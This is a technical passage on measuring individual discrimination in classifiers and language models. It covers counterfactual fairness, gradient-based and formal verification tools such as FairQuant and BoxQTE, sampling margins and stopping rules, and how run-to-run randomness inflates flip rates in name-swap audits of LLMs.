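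Popoola and Sheppard compare each applicant with the real person from the other group who is closest in financial attributes, such as income and credit score, and has the same recorded outcome. They take all other attributes, including the postcode, from that person. They do not claim that the comparison shows what would have happened to the same applicant. The recorded outcomes leave out applicants whom lenders refused.

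### Counterfactual fairness

A tester can also recalculate the rest of the record with a causal model, as in counterfactual situation testing. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use one to define fairness. A classifier is counterfactually fair if, for a person with profile x and protected value z,

P(Ŷ_z(U) = y | x, z) = P(Ŷ_z′(U) = y | x, z)

for every decision y and every other protected value z′. Here U stands for the background factors that the protected attribute does not cause, and Ŷ_z′(U) is the decision the person would have received if their protected value had been z′. The person's record provides information about U, which stays the same in both worlds.

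*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the calculation with Bob, a local man. A tax authority's classifier gives him a 20% probability of fraud. His income is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper models income as 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants.

1. Infer Bob's background factors from his record: U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
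2. Change N from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate his income: 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The classifier is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives him the same probability of fraud as an immigrant with an income of 0.7. If the effect of nationality on income were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the comparison would be with an immigrant who earns 0.5. If the effect were zero, the income would stay at 0.9, as in the flip test. A flip test therefore gives the counterfactual answer only when the protected attribute has no effect on any other attribute that the classifier uses.

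The two tests can give opposite results. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race drive red cars more often but are no more aggressive than other drivers. In a simple version, X = A + U, where X is the preference for red cars, A is 1 for that race and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness.

| Basis of the insurance price | Change only race | Change race and let car preference follow |
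|---|---|---|
| X (the formula ignores race) | Same price | Different price |
| X − A (the formula uses race) | Different price | Same price |

The formula that ignores race charges people of that race more than equally aggressive people of other races. The formula that uses race subtracts the part of car preference that race explains, which leaves aggressiveness (U). A flip test would give an individual discrimination rate of zero for the first formula and, if the price differences count as different decisions, 100% for the second.

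Kusner and colleagues measured how much accuracy their two counterfactually fair models lost on the law school data that Alvarez and Ruggieri later used. A model that used race, sex, grades and test scores predicted first-year law school grades with a root-mean-square error of 0.873. The fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929.

The larger drawback is the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can generally test its equations, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) concedes this too and adds that the definition of counterfactual fairness leaves the choice of protected attributes to human judgment.

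Valério and colleagues try to show how much the results depend on the causal model. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so they use an algorithm to propose many plausible graphs from resampled data and calculate the results for each. In a simulation with one protected attribute and two others, specifying that the protected attribute comes first in the causal order reduced the number of graphs from 327 to 109. For a logistic regression, it also reduced the average variance of a person's score across graphs from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

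Forbidding a direct link from the protected attribute to one of the other two made the scores even more stable, but it also lowered the measured share of changed decisions. Agreement among the graphs shows that they share assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong.

### Testing real records without changing them

The fAux test (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines real records without constructing a second person for comparison. It uses an auxiliary model, a second neural network that predicts the protected attribute from the rest of a record. For each real record, the tester compares the gradient of the classifier's score with the gradient of the auxiliary model's prediction. If the changes that make a record look more like a man's also raise the approval score, the classifier is using information about sex, even if it never receives sex as an input.

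Suppose a classifier's gradient for two attributes is (3, 4) and the auxiliary model's is (0, 2). In the version that works best overall, the tester scales both gradients to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), then multiplies the matching entries and adds the products to get 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A value near 1 or −1 means that the classifier relies on the same attributes that reveal sex, while a value near 0 means that it relies on attributes unrelated to sex.

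Castiglione and colleagues tested fAux on eight artificial datasets in which they knew which records received unfair treatment. They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 when the method ranks every unfairly treated record above all others. The scaled version of fAux scored between 0.82 and 1.00, while the unscaled version scored as low as 0.31. FlipTest, which generates counterparts, scored between 0.43 and 0.88.

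The test was no better than guessing when the training data were only slightly biased. It also did worse when the auxiliary model predicted the protected attribute poorly or when the classifier's gradients were extremely large. It needs access to gradients, so it doesn't work for a classifier that returns only decisions.

A tester gets a rate from fAux by choosing a cutoff and counting the records above it. This rate measures reliance on attributes that reveal a protected one, while a flip test measures changed decisions, so the two rates are not comparable. If income predicts sex, for example, fAux can flag a lender for using income. Castiglione and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such a rate.

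### Which question each choice answers

Each way of making pairs answers a different question about the same classifier.

| What the tester does | Question |
|---|---|
| Draws random inputs and changes only the protected attribute | For what share of all possible inputs does the attribute itself change the decision? |
| Copies real records and changes only the protected attribute | For what share of these applicants does it do so? |
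| Also updates dependent attributes by rule | Would the decision stay the same for a consistent record from the other group? |
| Recalculates the record with a causal model | Would this person have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group? |
| Compares gradients on real records | Does the decision rely on attributes that reveal the group? |

Galhotra and colleagues argue for testing the full input space because restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. For example, if a bank has never lent to people under 25, its past records cannot show whether its software treats young women differently from young men. This matters once the bank opens to younger customers. A company that sells the software to many banks also can't know in advance which applicants the software will have to handle.

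The measurements by Xiao and colleagues don't refute this argument, because a classifier can have a higher rate on real records and still discriminate in regions that contain no records. But they show that the rate over the full input space can be lower than the rate among real applicants. The census network discriminated by race on 7% of random inputs and 16% of real records. A bank that wants to know how its classifier treats current applicants needs the rate on real records, and the classifier's supplier needs both rates.

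## Estimating the rate and its error

A tester who draws inputs at random and runs the flip test on each gets an estimate of the individual discrimination rate. The arithmetic is simplest for a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same input the same decision. (Many language models don't, so some of their flips come from chance.)

### Flips divided by draws

The estimate p is the number of flips divided by the number of draws n. Its margin of error is

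margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%. Each draw costs at least two runs of the classifier.

The tester doesn't know p before sampling but can plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, where the margin of error is widest. A margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence then takes 2.576² × 0.25/0.05², or about 664 draws. This number doesn't depend on the size of the input space, so it is the same for a million possible inputs as for 4.81 billion.

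A margin in percentage points is of little use when flips are rare. If the true rate is 0.04%, a tester with an estimate accurate to 5 points can't distinguish it from a rate a hundred times higher. The tester needs an error that is small relative to the rate. A relative error of 10% means a margin of 0.004 points, and at 95% confidence this takes 1.96² × 0.0004 × 0.9996/0.00004², or about 960,000 draws.

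| True rate | Draws for a 5-point margin (99% confidence) | Draws for a 10% relative error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 664 | 384 |
| 10% | 239 | about 3,500 |
| 1% | 27 | about 38,000 |
| 0.04% | 2 | about 960,000 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. The 27 draws in the third row would usually contain no flips, and the formula is unreliable for so few. In the last column, the samples for the two lowest rates each contain about 380 flips. For rare flips, the relative error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of flips, so 100 flips give a relative error of about 20%.

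The same formula works for real records if they are a random sample of the applicants of interest. Verma and Rubin's rate of 8.8% came from 1,000 credit applicants, so its margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.8 points.

### When to stop drawing

After a minimum number of draws, Themis recalculates the margin of error with each new draw and stops when the margin falls below the tester's limit or the number of draws reaches a preset maximum. Galhotra and colleagues used a limit of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence when they searched for sets of attributes with high scores. A rate far from 50% needs fewer draws for the same margin, so this rule avoids unnecessary sampling.

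The rule fails when the sample contains no flips. The estimate p is then zero, so p(1 − p) is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, however few draws the tester has made. Themis stops at its first check and reports a rate of zero with a margin of zero. If every draw so far has flipped, the margin is also zero, and Themis stops and reports a rate of one.

Suppose the first check comes after 30 draws. A classifier with a true rate of 5% has a 21% chance of showing no flips by then (0.95³⁰). With a true rate of 10%, the chance is still 4%, and the rule then reports zero, which is 10 points too low. With a 5-point margin at 99% confidence, errors that large should occur in at most 1% of samples. If only one flip has appeared by draw 52, the rule stops there with an estimate of 1.9%. Checking after every draw makes the problem worse by giving the rule many chances to stop when the estimate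 happens to be low.

Galhotra and colleagues also report scores as low as 0.05%. Even with only one flip, a score that low requires about 2,000 draws, so those runs must have used a much tighter limit or a much larger minimum.

When a sample has no flips, a better upper bound is the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no flips in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% confidence bound of about 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 draws and 0.3% for 1,000. A tester who wants to show that a rate is below 0.04% needs about 7,500 draws without a flip. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n.

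One way to repair the stopping rule is to replace the formula with the standard Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero. With no flips, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), so a tester who requires the upper end to be below 5% at 99% confidence needs at least 127 draws. If flips are rare, the tester can instead draw until the sample contains a set number of them, such as 384 for a relative error of about 10%. This method needs a limit on draws, because the test would never end on a classifier that never discriminates. If the test reaches the limit without a flip, the tester reports 3/n.

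### Averaging many trials

Udeshi and colleagues estimated the rates of their census classifiers by repeated sampling. In each trial they drew 1,000 random inputs and calculated the share that were discriminatory. They then averaged the shares, and the average stabilized after about 400 trials.

Averaging 400 trials of 1,000 draws gives exactly the same estimate as one sample of 400,000 draws. If trial i contains mᵢ discriminatory inputs, then

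(1/400) × Σ (mᵢ/1,000) = (Σ mᵢ)/400,000.

Splitting the sample into trials doesn't change the error either. For a rate of 3.86%, the share in a single trial has a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points. Averaging 400 trials divides this by 20, the square root of 400, which gives a standard error of 0.03 points and a margin of error of 0.06. The formula gives the same margin for a single sample of 400,000 draws. The spread between trials is still a useful check on the formula.

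The table compares the intervals that Udeshi and colleagues report with the margins that 400,000 draws should give.

| Classifier | Estimated rate | Reported 95% interval | Expected margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.84% | 8.78% to 8.91% | 0.09 |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 7.14% to 8.32% | 0.08 |
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.86% | 3.76% to 3.95% | 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.45% to 0.51% | 0.02 |
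| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.36% to 0.42% | 0.02 |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.33% | 0.14% to 0.51% | 0.02 |

The reported interval is about seven times wider than expected for the ensemble, about ten times wider for the standard support vector machine, and slightly narrower for the random forest. The number of draws therefore probably differed between classifiers, or the intervals come from a different calculation.

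The width of the interval matters when judging a repair. After retraining, the estimated rate for the standard support vector machine fell by almost two thirds, from 0.33% to 0.12%. But based on the reported intervals, this drop of 0.21 percentage points has a margin of about 0.19 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.40 points. A tester can usually get a tighter comparison by running both versions of a classifier on the same draws, because an unusual sample then affects both in similar ways.

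### Several variants of one profile

The margin formula assumes independent draws. Inputs from a directed search are not independent, which is one more reason not to treat a search yield as a rate. Pairs from a random sample are not independent either if the tester makes several from each profile and counts each pair separately.

Suppose a tester takes 200 random profiles and tries five values of race on each, which makes ten pairs per profile and 2,000 pairs in total. For 40 of the profiles, the classifier treats one value differently from the other four, so four of the ten pairs flip. The per-pair rate is 160/2,000, or 8%. The formula with n = 2,000 gives a margin of 1.2 points, but this is too small because pairs from the same profile are not independent. The correct margin, calculated from the flip rates of the 200 independent profiles, is 2.2 points.

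The tester can find the correct margin by resampling whole profiles, a procedure known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 profiles from the 200 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all ten pairs of each profile drawn, and calculate the rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the rates and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

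Resampling single pairs would make the margin too narrow. Like the formula, the bootstrap fails when no pair in the sample flips, because no resample can then contain a flip and the interval runs from zero to zero. The 3/n bound still works, but n has to be the number of profiles. With 200 profiles and no flips, the upper limit on the share of profiles with any flip is 1.5%, not the 0.15% calculated from 2,000 pairs.

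### Proving the share for a neural network

No sample can prove that a classifier never discriminates. A tester can run the classifier on every input if the input space is small. For a large space, a program can prove results for whole regions at once and add up the regions' sizes.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, do this for neural networks with a protected attribute that has two values. They illustrate it with a tiny network that makes hiring decisions from an interview score (1 to 5), sex, and years of experience (0 to 5). These form 30 profiles. The network's output for a woman and for a man with the same profile is

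woman = 0.2 × max(0, 2s + 1.2e) − max(0, −0.2s + 0.4e),

man = 0.2 × max(0, 2s + 1.2e + 0.5) − max(0, −0.2s + 0.4e + 0.7),

where s is the interview score and e is the experience. The network hires anyone whose output is above zero. For example, a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience has an output of 0.12 and gets the job. A man with the same profile has −0.48 and doesn't.

FairQuant checks a whole region of profiles at once. It calculates a range that is certain to contain every output for women in the region, and another for men. If both ranges lie above zero, or both lie below, every profile in the region is fair. If one lies above and the other below, every profile is discriminatory. Otherwise the region is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two and repeats the calculation on each half. The ranges may be wider than the true range of outputs, so a region can remain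 undecided even if all its profiles are fair, but a result of fair or discriminatory is always correct.

On the hiring network, it works like this:

1. For all 30 profiles, the range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both include zero, so the result is undecided.
2. FairQuant estimates which attribute has the most influence on the output, here the interview score, and splits it into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5.
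3. For scores of 4 and 5, all outputs are at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men. These 12 profiles are fair, which is 40% of the space.
4. It splits the remaining region again and proves that the 6 profiles with a score of 3 are fair, another 20%.

Checking the last 12 profiles by hand shows that 6 are discriminatory, all in favour of women, so the rate is 6 of 30, or 20%.

The individual discrimination rate is at least the share that FairQuant proves unfair, and at most that share plus the undecided share. The table shows five of the 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested, with a time limit of 30 minutes each.

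| Data and protected attribute | Neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 24 | 97.27% | 2.72% | 0% | 0.01 seconds |
| COMPAS, race | 10,000 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% | 101 seconds |
| German credit, age | 124 | 99.80% | 0% | 0.19% | 1.2 seconds |
| Bank marketing, age | 80 | 94.23% | 0% | 5.76% | 4.8 seconds |
| Census income, sex | 128 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% | 4 minutes |

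The rate is known almost exactly for all seven COMPAS networks and ranges from 1.8% to 2.7%. The COMPAS data have only 6 attributes, while the other datasets have 13 to 20, so the number of attributes seems to affect how precisely the rate can be computed more than the number of neurons does. For the census network in the last row, the rate is known only to be above zero and at most about 81%. Sampling 10,000 random draws would estimate it with a margin of error of one percentage point or less at 95% confidence, but wouldn't be a proof.

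FairQuant found discriminatory inputs in all 25 networks trained on the other three datasets, but it proved no region unfair in any of them. One reason is that a region counts as unfair only if every profile in it is discriminatory, and discriminatory profiles often form a thin band that rarely fills a whole region. Another is a deliberate shortcut in which FairQuant, after splitting a region 15 times, tests up to ten random inputs there and leaves the region undecided if it finds a flip. It splits no region more than 20 times, by which point the region is about a millionth of the input space. Kim and colleagues expect deeper splitting to improve the results, but it would take longer.

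Fairify, an earlier program, uses a constraint solver and a fixed division of the input space. In half an hour on the census network in the table, it proved nothing about any part of the space.

### Exact shares for tree ensembles

Banks and other companies often use tree ensembles to classify people from tables of personal data. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts a person by a few yes-or-no questions. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, December 2025) introduced BoxQTE, a program that calculates the exact rate for such a classifier.

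It works because each question in a tree ensemble splits one attribute at a fixed value. The trees together therefore divide the input space into boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same score. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, one box contains everyone with an income from 300 to 600, a race coded 0 or 1, and an age under 50.

Suppose the classifier approves everyone in this box and refuses everyone in another box with incomes from 500 to 800, races coded 2 to 4, and ages under 50. The boxes overlap in income from 500 to 600. Anyone in the first box with an income in that range would move to the second box and be refused if their race changed to 2, 3 or 4. The reverse holds for people in the second box. If incomes range from 0 to 1,000 and ages from 0 to 100, the overlap covers a tenth of the incomes and about half of the ages, so these two boxes alone make about 5% of the input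 space discriminatory.

BoxQTE uses a constraint solver to find all such pairs of boxes without comparing every box with every other. It also gives upper and lower limits on the rate at any time during the calculation. If the boxes examined so far cover 70% of the input space, and the discriminatory inputs in them make up 2% of the space, the rate is between 2% and 32%. BoxQTE examines the largest boxes first, which narrows this range faster.

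Zhao and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep. The table shows the rates under the strict definition, which compares identical profiles.

| Data and protected attribute | Individual discrimination rate | Time for exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8.17% | 102 seconds |
| German credit, sex | 2.19% | 31 seconds |
| COMPAS, sex | 1.46% | 34 seconds |
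| Census income, age | 0.36% | 26 seconds |
| German credit, age | 0.04% | 27 seconds |
| Census income, sex | 0% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Census income, race | 0% | under 0.1 seconds |

BoxQTE proved that these rates are zero, which no random sample could do. It probably found the proofs so quickly because none of the trees splits on sex or race.

Estimating the 0.04% rate for age in the German credit data to within 10% takes about 960,000 random draws. In one hour, Themis found 12 discriminatory inputs for this classifier, and the best of four testing programs found 1,930. BoxQTE took 27 seconds to map all the discriminatory regions and another 5 to generate 999,987 examples from them. This comparison overstates BoxQTE's advantage for measuring a rate, because a well-written script can run 50 small trees on a million inputs in seconds, which is enough to estimate the 0.04% by plain sampling.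 BoxQTE's advantages are that it gives the exact rate, maps where the discrimination occurs, and can prove that a rate is zero.

BoxQTE finished within the ten-minute limit in all 25 settings, some of which also allowed numerical attributes to differ by up to 10% of their range. It took 131 seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues also adapted FairQuant's repeated splitting to tree ensembles, but the best version finished in only 9 of the 25 settings.

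The main limitation is that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. With the 10% tolerance, the classifiers for the law school data already took more than nine minutes. Zhao and colleagues saw no significant gain in accuracy from larger ensembles on their datasets, but companies with more data may use hundreds of deeper trees.

### A share of the input space is not a share of the population

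A proof removes the sampling error, but FairQuant and BoxQTE still measure a share of the input space, as Themis does, so even a proven rate can differ widely from the rate among a bank's real applicants.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages assume uniformly distributed attributes, and write that the method extends easily to other distributions. To extend it, the tester replaces the size of each region with the share of the population in it, which requires knowing that share. Multiplying the distributions of single attributes is not enough, because attributes such as age and income are related. A tester who has real records can more simply run the flip test on them and report the margin of error.

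A proven rate of zero applies to every population, because a classifier that doesn't discriminate anywhere in the input space can't discriminate in a population drawn from it. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a way to train neural networks that keeps this property. The researchers used Fairify to prove that the starting networks were fair over the whole input space. After training, they flipped the protected attribute in each test record, and no decision changed. That check alone would have covered only the test records.

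### How bad the worst cases are

The individual discrimination rate measures how many people the classifier treats differently from similar people, but not how large the differences are. Two types of test are based on the most extreme cases instead.

Maity and colleagues start from a sample of records with known outcomes. For each record, they use the gradient to search for a similar person on whom the classifier does much worse. They measure the classifier's performance with a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the recorded outcome. If a classifier gives the true outcome a probability of 80% for the original person and 60% for the similar one, a common loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, a ratio of 2.3.

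The test averages these ratios over all records and subtracts an allowance for sampling error:

T = average ratio − 1.645 × (standard deviation of the ratios)/√n.

The test rejects the classifier as unfair if T is above 1.25. With 400 records, an average ratio of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, T is about 1.34, so the classifier fails. If the true average ratio is 1.25 or less, the test wrongly rejects the classifier at most about 5% of the time when the sample is large. The threshold comes from the US four-fifths rule, under which any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The analogy is loose because the rule compares groups, while the test compares similar individuals.

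Maity and colleagues tried this on networks that predict income from census data without receiving race or sex. A flip test would give all these networks a rate of zero. The distance Maity and colleagues used ignored differences that help predict race or sex, so the search could also find discrimination through proxies. A standard network had an average T of 3.68, and the test rejected it in all ten repetitions. A network trained for individual fairness had an average T of 1.02, and the test never rejected it. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for high and low earners, was 76.5%, compared with 81.7% for the standard network.

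The test needs access to gradients and recorded outcomes, and its result depends on how the distance between people is measured. In a simulation, rotating the distance metric by only five to ten degrees made the test reject some fair classifiers. The search may also miss the similar person for whom the classifier does worst, so passing the test doesn't guarantee fairness. Maity and colleagues recommend running as many search steps as the budget allows.

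In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) estimate how large the biggest differences in a classifier's scores are likely to be when only the protected attribute changes. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as the hottest day of a summer. They flip the protected attribute in each record, calculate the change in score, and fit a distribution from this theory to the 50 largest increases. If the data contain too few extreme cases for a reliable fit, they use a generative model to add similar records. The fitted distribution gives a return level, which is the largest increase to expect in a given number of people.

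One test used a neural network that predicts income from census data, with race as the protected attribute. On average, changing the recorded race lowered the score of white people by 0.04 and raised the score of Black people by 0.03. The extremes were much further apart than these averages. The table shows the return levels for the original network and for a version repaired with a method that reduces the gap in error rates between groups.

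| Number of people | Original, white | Original, Black | Repaired, white | Repaired, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Among 1,000 Black people, the most affected person would be expected to score 0.42 higher if their record listed them as white. The repair reduced the average gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.02 but made the extreme cases far worse for both groups. Across their experiments, Monjezi and colleagues found that repairs aimed at average fairness significantly increased the worst-case difference in 35% of cases.

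Return levels are extrapolations, and some are uncertain. The repaired network's return level of 0.80 has a margin of error of 0.18. The fit was good enough to extrapolate in 76 of 80 cases, but could not give a reliable limit in the other four. Return levels also measure scores rather than decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, a rise in score from 0.05 to 0.47 would not change the decision, so it would not count towards the individual discrimination rate.

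## Language models: swapped names and decisions that vary between runs

A language model takes text as input, so a tester makes a pair by editing words instead of changing a field in a record. The edit usually changes more than the protected attribute. Many language models can also give different decisions on the same text, so some flips happen by chance.

### Making pairs from text

Early tests used single sentences. In *ASTRAEA*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay wrote grammars (sets of rules for building sentences) and let a program fill in the words. One rule produces "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's service for detecting emotion in text scored the first sentence −0.7 (negative) and the second 0.6 (positive), so the two form a discriminatory pair with occupation as the protected attribute.

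The program then finds the words most common in such pairs and uses them more often, much like the directed searches on tables. It generated about 573,000 test cases for 18 language systems and found a fairness violation in 18% of the cases. A grammar checker accepted 97.4% of the sentences, and 205 people judged them 81% as meaningful as human-written sentences. The 18% rate applies only to sentences that the grammars can produce.

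Audits of large language models use whole cases, such as a job application or a patient's notes, but differ in what they edit. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested emergency triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They changed the patient's gender and first name together and kept the symptoms, vital signs and medications the same. *AgentFairBench* changes only the name. *Instability Floors* uses a one-line description that states race, sex, age, insurance and command of English.

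Names suggest more than race and gender. For *AgentFairBench*, ten volunteers rated the test's 30 names, seeing only the names. They recognised the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97% of ratings. But they associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and white-coded names in none. They assumed that people with Hispanic-coded names were born abroad in 95% of ratings, and they found Black-coded names less familiar than the others. If a model rates Jamal Washington below Greg Walsh, the tester knows that the name made a difference, but not whether the reason was race, class or familiarity.

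Stating the attribute directly avoids this mixture but tests something narrower. A model might ignore the word "Black" in a description and still respond to a name or a postcode. The wording also has to be parallel across groups. An early version of the descriptions in *Instability Floors* mentioned English proficiency only for patients with limited English, which made their descriptions longer. The current version includes either "full English" or "limited English" for every patient.

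### What chance adds to the flip rate

A language model's decisions vary between runs because it usually chooses each word of its answer at random from the likely ones. *Instability Floors*, the September 2026 paper that introduced the FairMedAgent test program, gives an exact formula for how this variation affects the flip rate.

Suppose a model approves an application with probability p under one name and q under the other, and the runs are independent. A flip occurs if the model approves only the first version or only the second:

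flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

If the tester submits the first version twice, the two decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For the second version, the probability is 2q(1 − q). The average of these two disagreement rates is

average disagreement = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². Therefore

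expected flip rate = average run-to-run disagreement + (p − q)².

With approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the disagreement rates are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. Adding the squared effect, 0.1² = 0.01, gives an expected flip rate of 0.50.

| First name | Second name | Average disagreement | Squared effect | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
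| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same flip rate, although swapping the name has no effect in one and changes the approval probability by ten percentage points in the other. A flip rate no higher than the run-to-run disagreement is therefore not evidence of fairness. The last row shows a deterministic classifier, which has no run-to-run disagreement, so swapping the name caused every flip.

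The tester has to measure the disagreement under both names. In the third row, the disagreement under the first name is 0.18, higher than the flip rate of 0.10. A tester who measured only that disagreement would conclude that there were fewer flips than chance would produce, and would miss the ten-point effect.

The same formula holds for averages over many profiles, so the flip rate minus the average disagreement estimates the average squared effect. The square root of that difference is a typical effect size. If the flip rate is one point above the average disagreement, the typical effect is about ten points. A difference this small is hard to measure precisely. When the flip rate is near 50%, estimating it with a margin of error of one point at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 pairs, not counting the runs needed to measure the disagreement.

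If the decision has more than two possible values, as triage levels do, similar algebra gives half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities instead of (p − q)².

### How often models disagree with themselves

*Instability Floors* measured how often identical runs disagreed on 16 invented patient cases. A model handled each case in several steps, including triage, ordering tests and prescribing, and the researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions. They ran each case ten times with nothing changed, which gives 45 pairs of runs per case. The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 11.7%.

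Disagreement varied widely around this average. The model's answers differed between runs in 2.2% of comparisons about admission to intensive care and in 17.9% about whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for caution, so the model may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way all ten times, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

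The rates for five other models tested on the same cases ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The lowest and highest rates both came from small models with about four billion parameters, so size did not predict the rate. The researchers also repeated the test at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Default settings | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
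| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |

The four models with results in the last column ran on the researchers' own computer. A seventh model, hosted by another company, still gave different decisions between runs in 2.4% of comparisons at temperature 0, down from 10.0% at temperature 1. Hosted models process many users' requests together, and small rounding differences between batches can change which word is most likely.

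Temperature 0 also changes what the tester is measuring. Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.49 under one name and 0.51 under another, and it gives its decision as a single word. At temperature 0 it always refuses the application under the first name and approves it under the second, so the flip rate is 100%. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, it approves both and the flip rate is zero, although the name has a much larger effect on the probability of approval. An audit should therefore use the deployed system's settings.

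Running each case several times and taking the majority decision also reduces disagreement. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a majority of five runs lowered disagreement from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). The reduction depends on how evenly the model's decisions on a case are split. If the model approves 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, and two majorities of five disagree only 1.7% of the time. If it approves 50% of the time, the majority is as random as a single run.

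Voting also changes the effect of a name. A majority vote of five runs turns approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.68, but it shrinks differences between very low probabilities. A tester should use voting only if the deployed system does.

### The signed test

If the name has no effect on any profile, a flip is as likely to favour one name as the other. A tester can therefore look for a real effect by checking whether flips favour one group. The standard method is the McNemar test, which ignores pairs with equal decisions and treats each remaining pair as a coin toss.

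Suppose a model approves profiles with probability 0.5 under the first name and 0.6 under the second. In a test of 100 profiles, about 20 should be approved only under the first name and 30 only under the second. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 profiles, the expected split is 80 to 120, and a fair coin produces one at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The test needs only one run per name for each profile, and far fewer profiles than comparing the flip rate with the disagreement.

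In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 loan profiles received different decisions, and those 20 split 12 to 8. If a language model had made each decision in a single run, all 20 differences could be due to chance, because 20 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time.

The signed test fails when effects cancel. If a name raises the approval probability by ten points for half the profiles and lowers it by ten for the other half, the flips favour each group equally often. *Instability Floors* simulated such a case with 300 profiles, using the main model's approval rates and repeating each simulation 2,000 times.

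| Simulated effect of the name | Flip rate | Average disagreement | Share of simulations in which the signed test found an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Up to 10 points in the same direction for all | 12.2% | 11.5% | 94.4% |
| Up to 10 points up for half, down for half | 11.7% | 11.1% | 5.2% |

The signed test almost always found the effect that favoured one group throughout but almost never found the opposing effects, even though the flip rate was almost the same in both cases. The test therefore tends to miss opposing effects, as the net measure in housing audits does.

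A tester can look for cancellation by dividing the profiles into types before the test and testing each type separately. Young and Matthews found an example in GPT-4.1-Nano's ratings of how urgently patients needed care. When the male and female versions of a patient got different ratings, the woman was rated less urgent 1.11 times as often as the man, which chance could explain. The ratio was 0.80 among patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 among those aged 65 and over.

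### More groups produce more chance differences

Random variation also inflates the per-input count when a test compares more than two groups, because each group adds another chance for the model's decision to differ between runs.

*AgentFairBench* calculates the increase. If a model approves a profile with probability π whatever the name, the chance that k runs do not all agree is

1 − πᵏ − (1 − π)ᵏ.

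Two runs disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), where π is the approval rate. At an approval rate of 0.1, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs do not all agree 46.9% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

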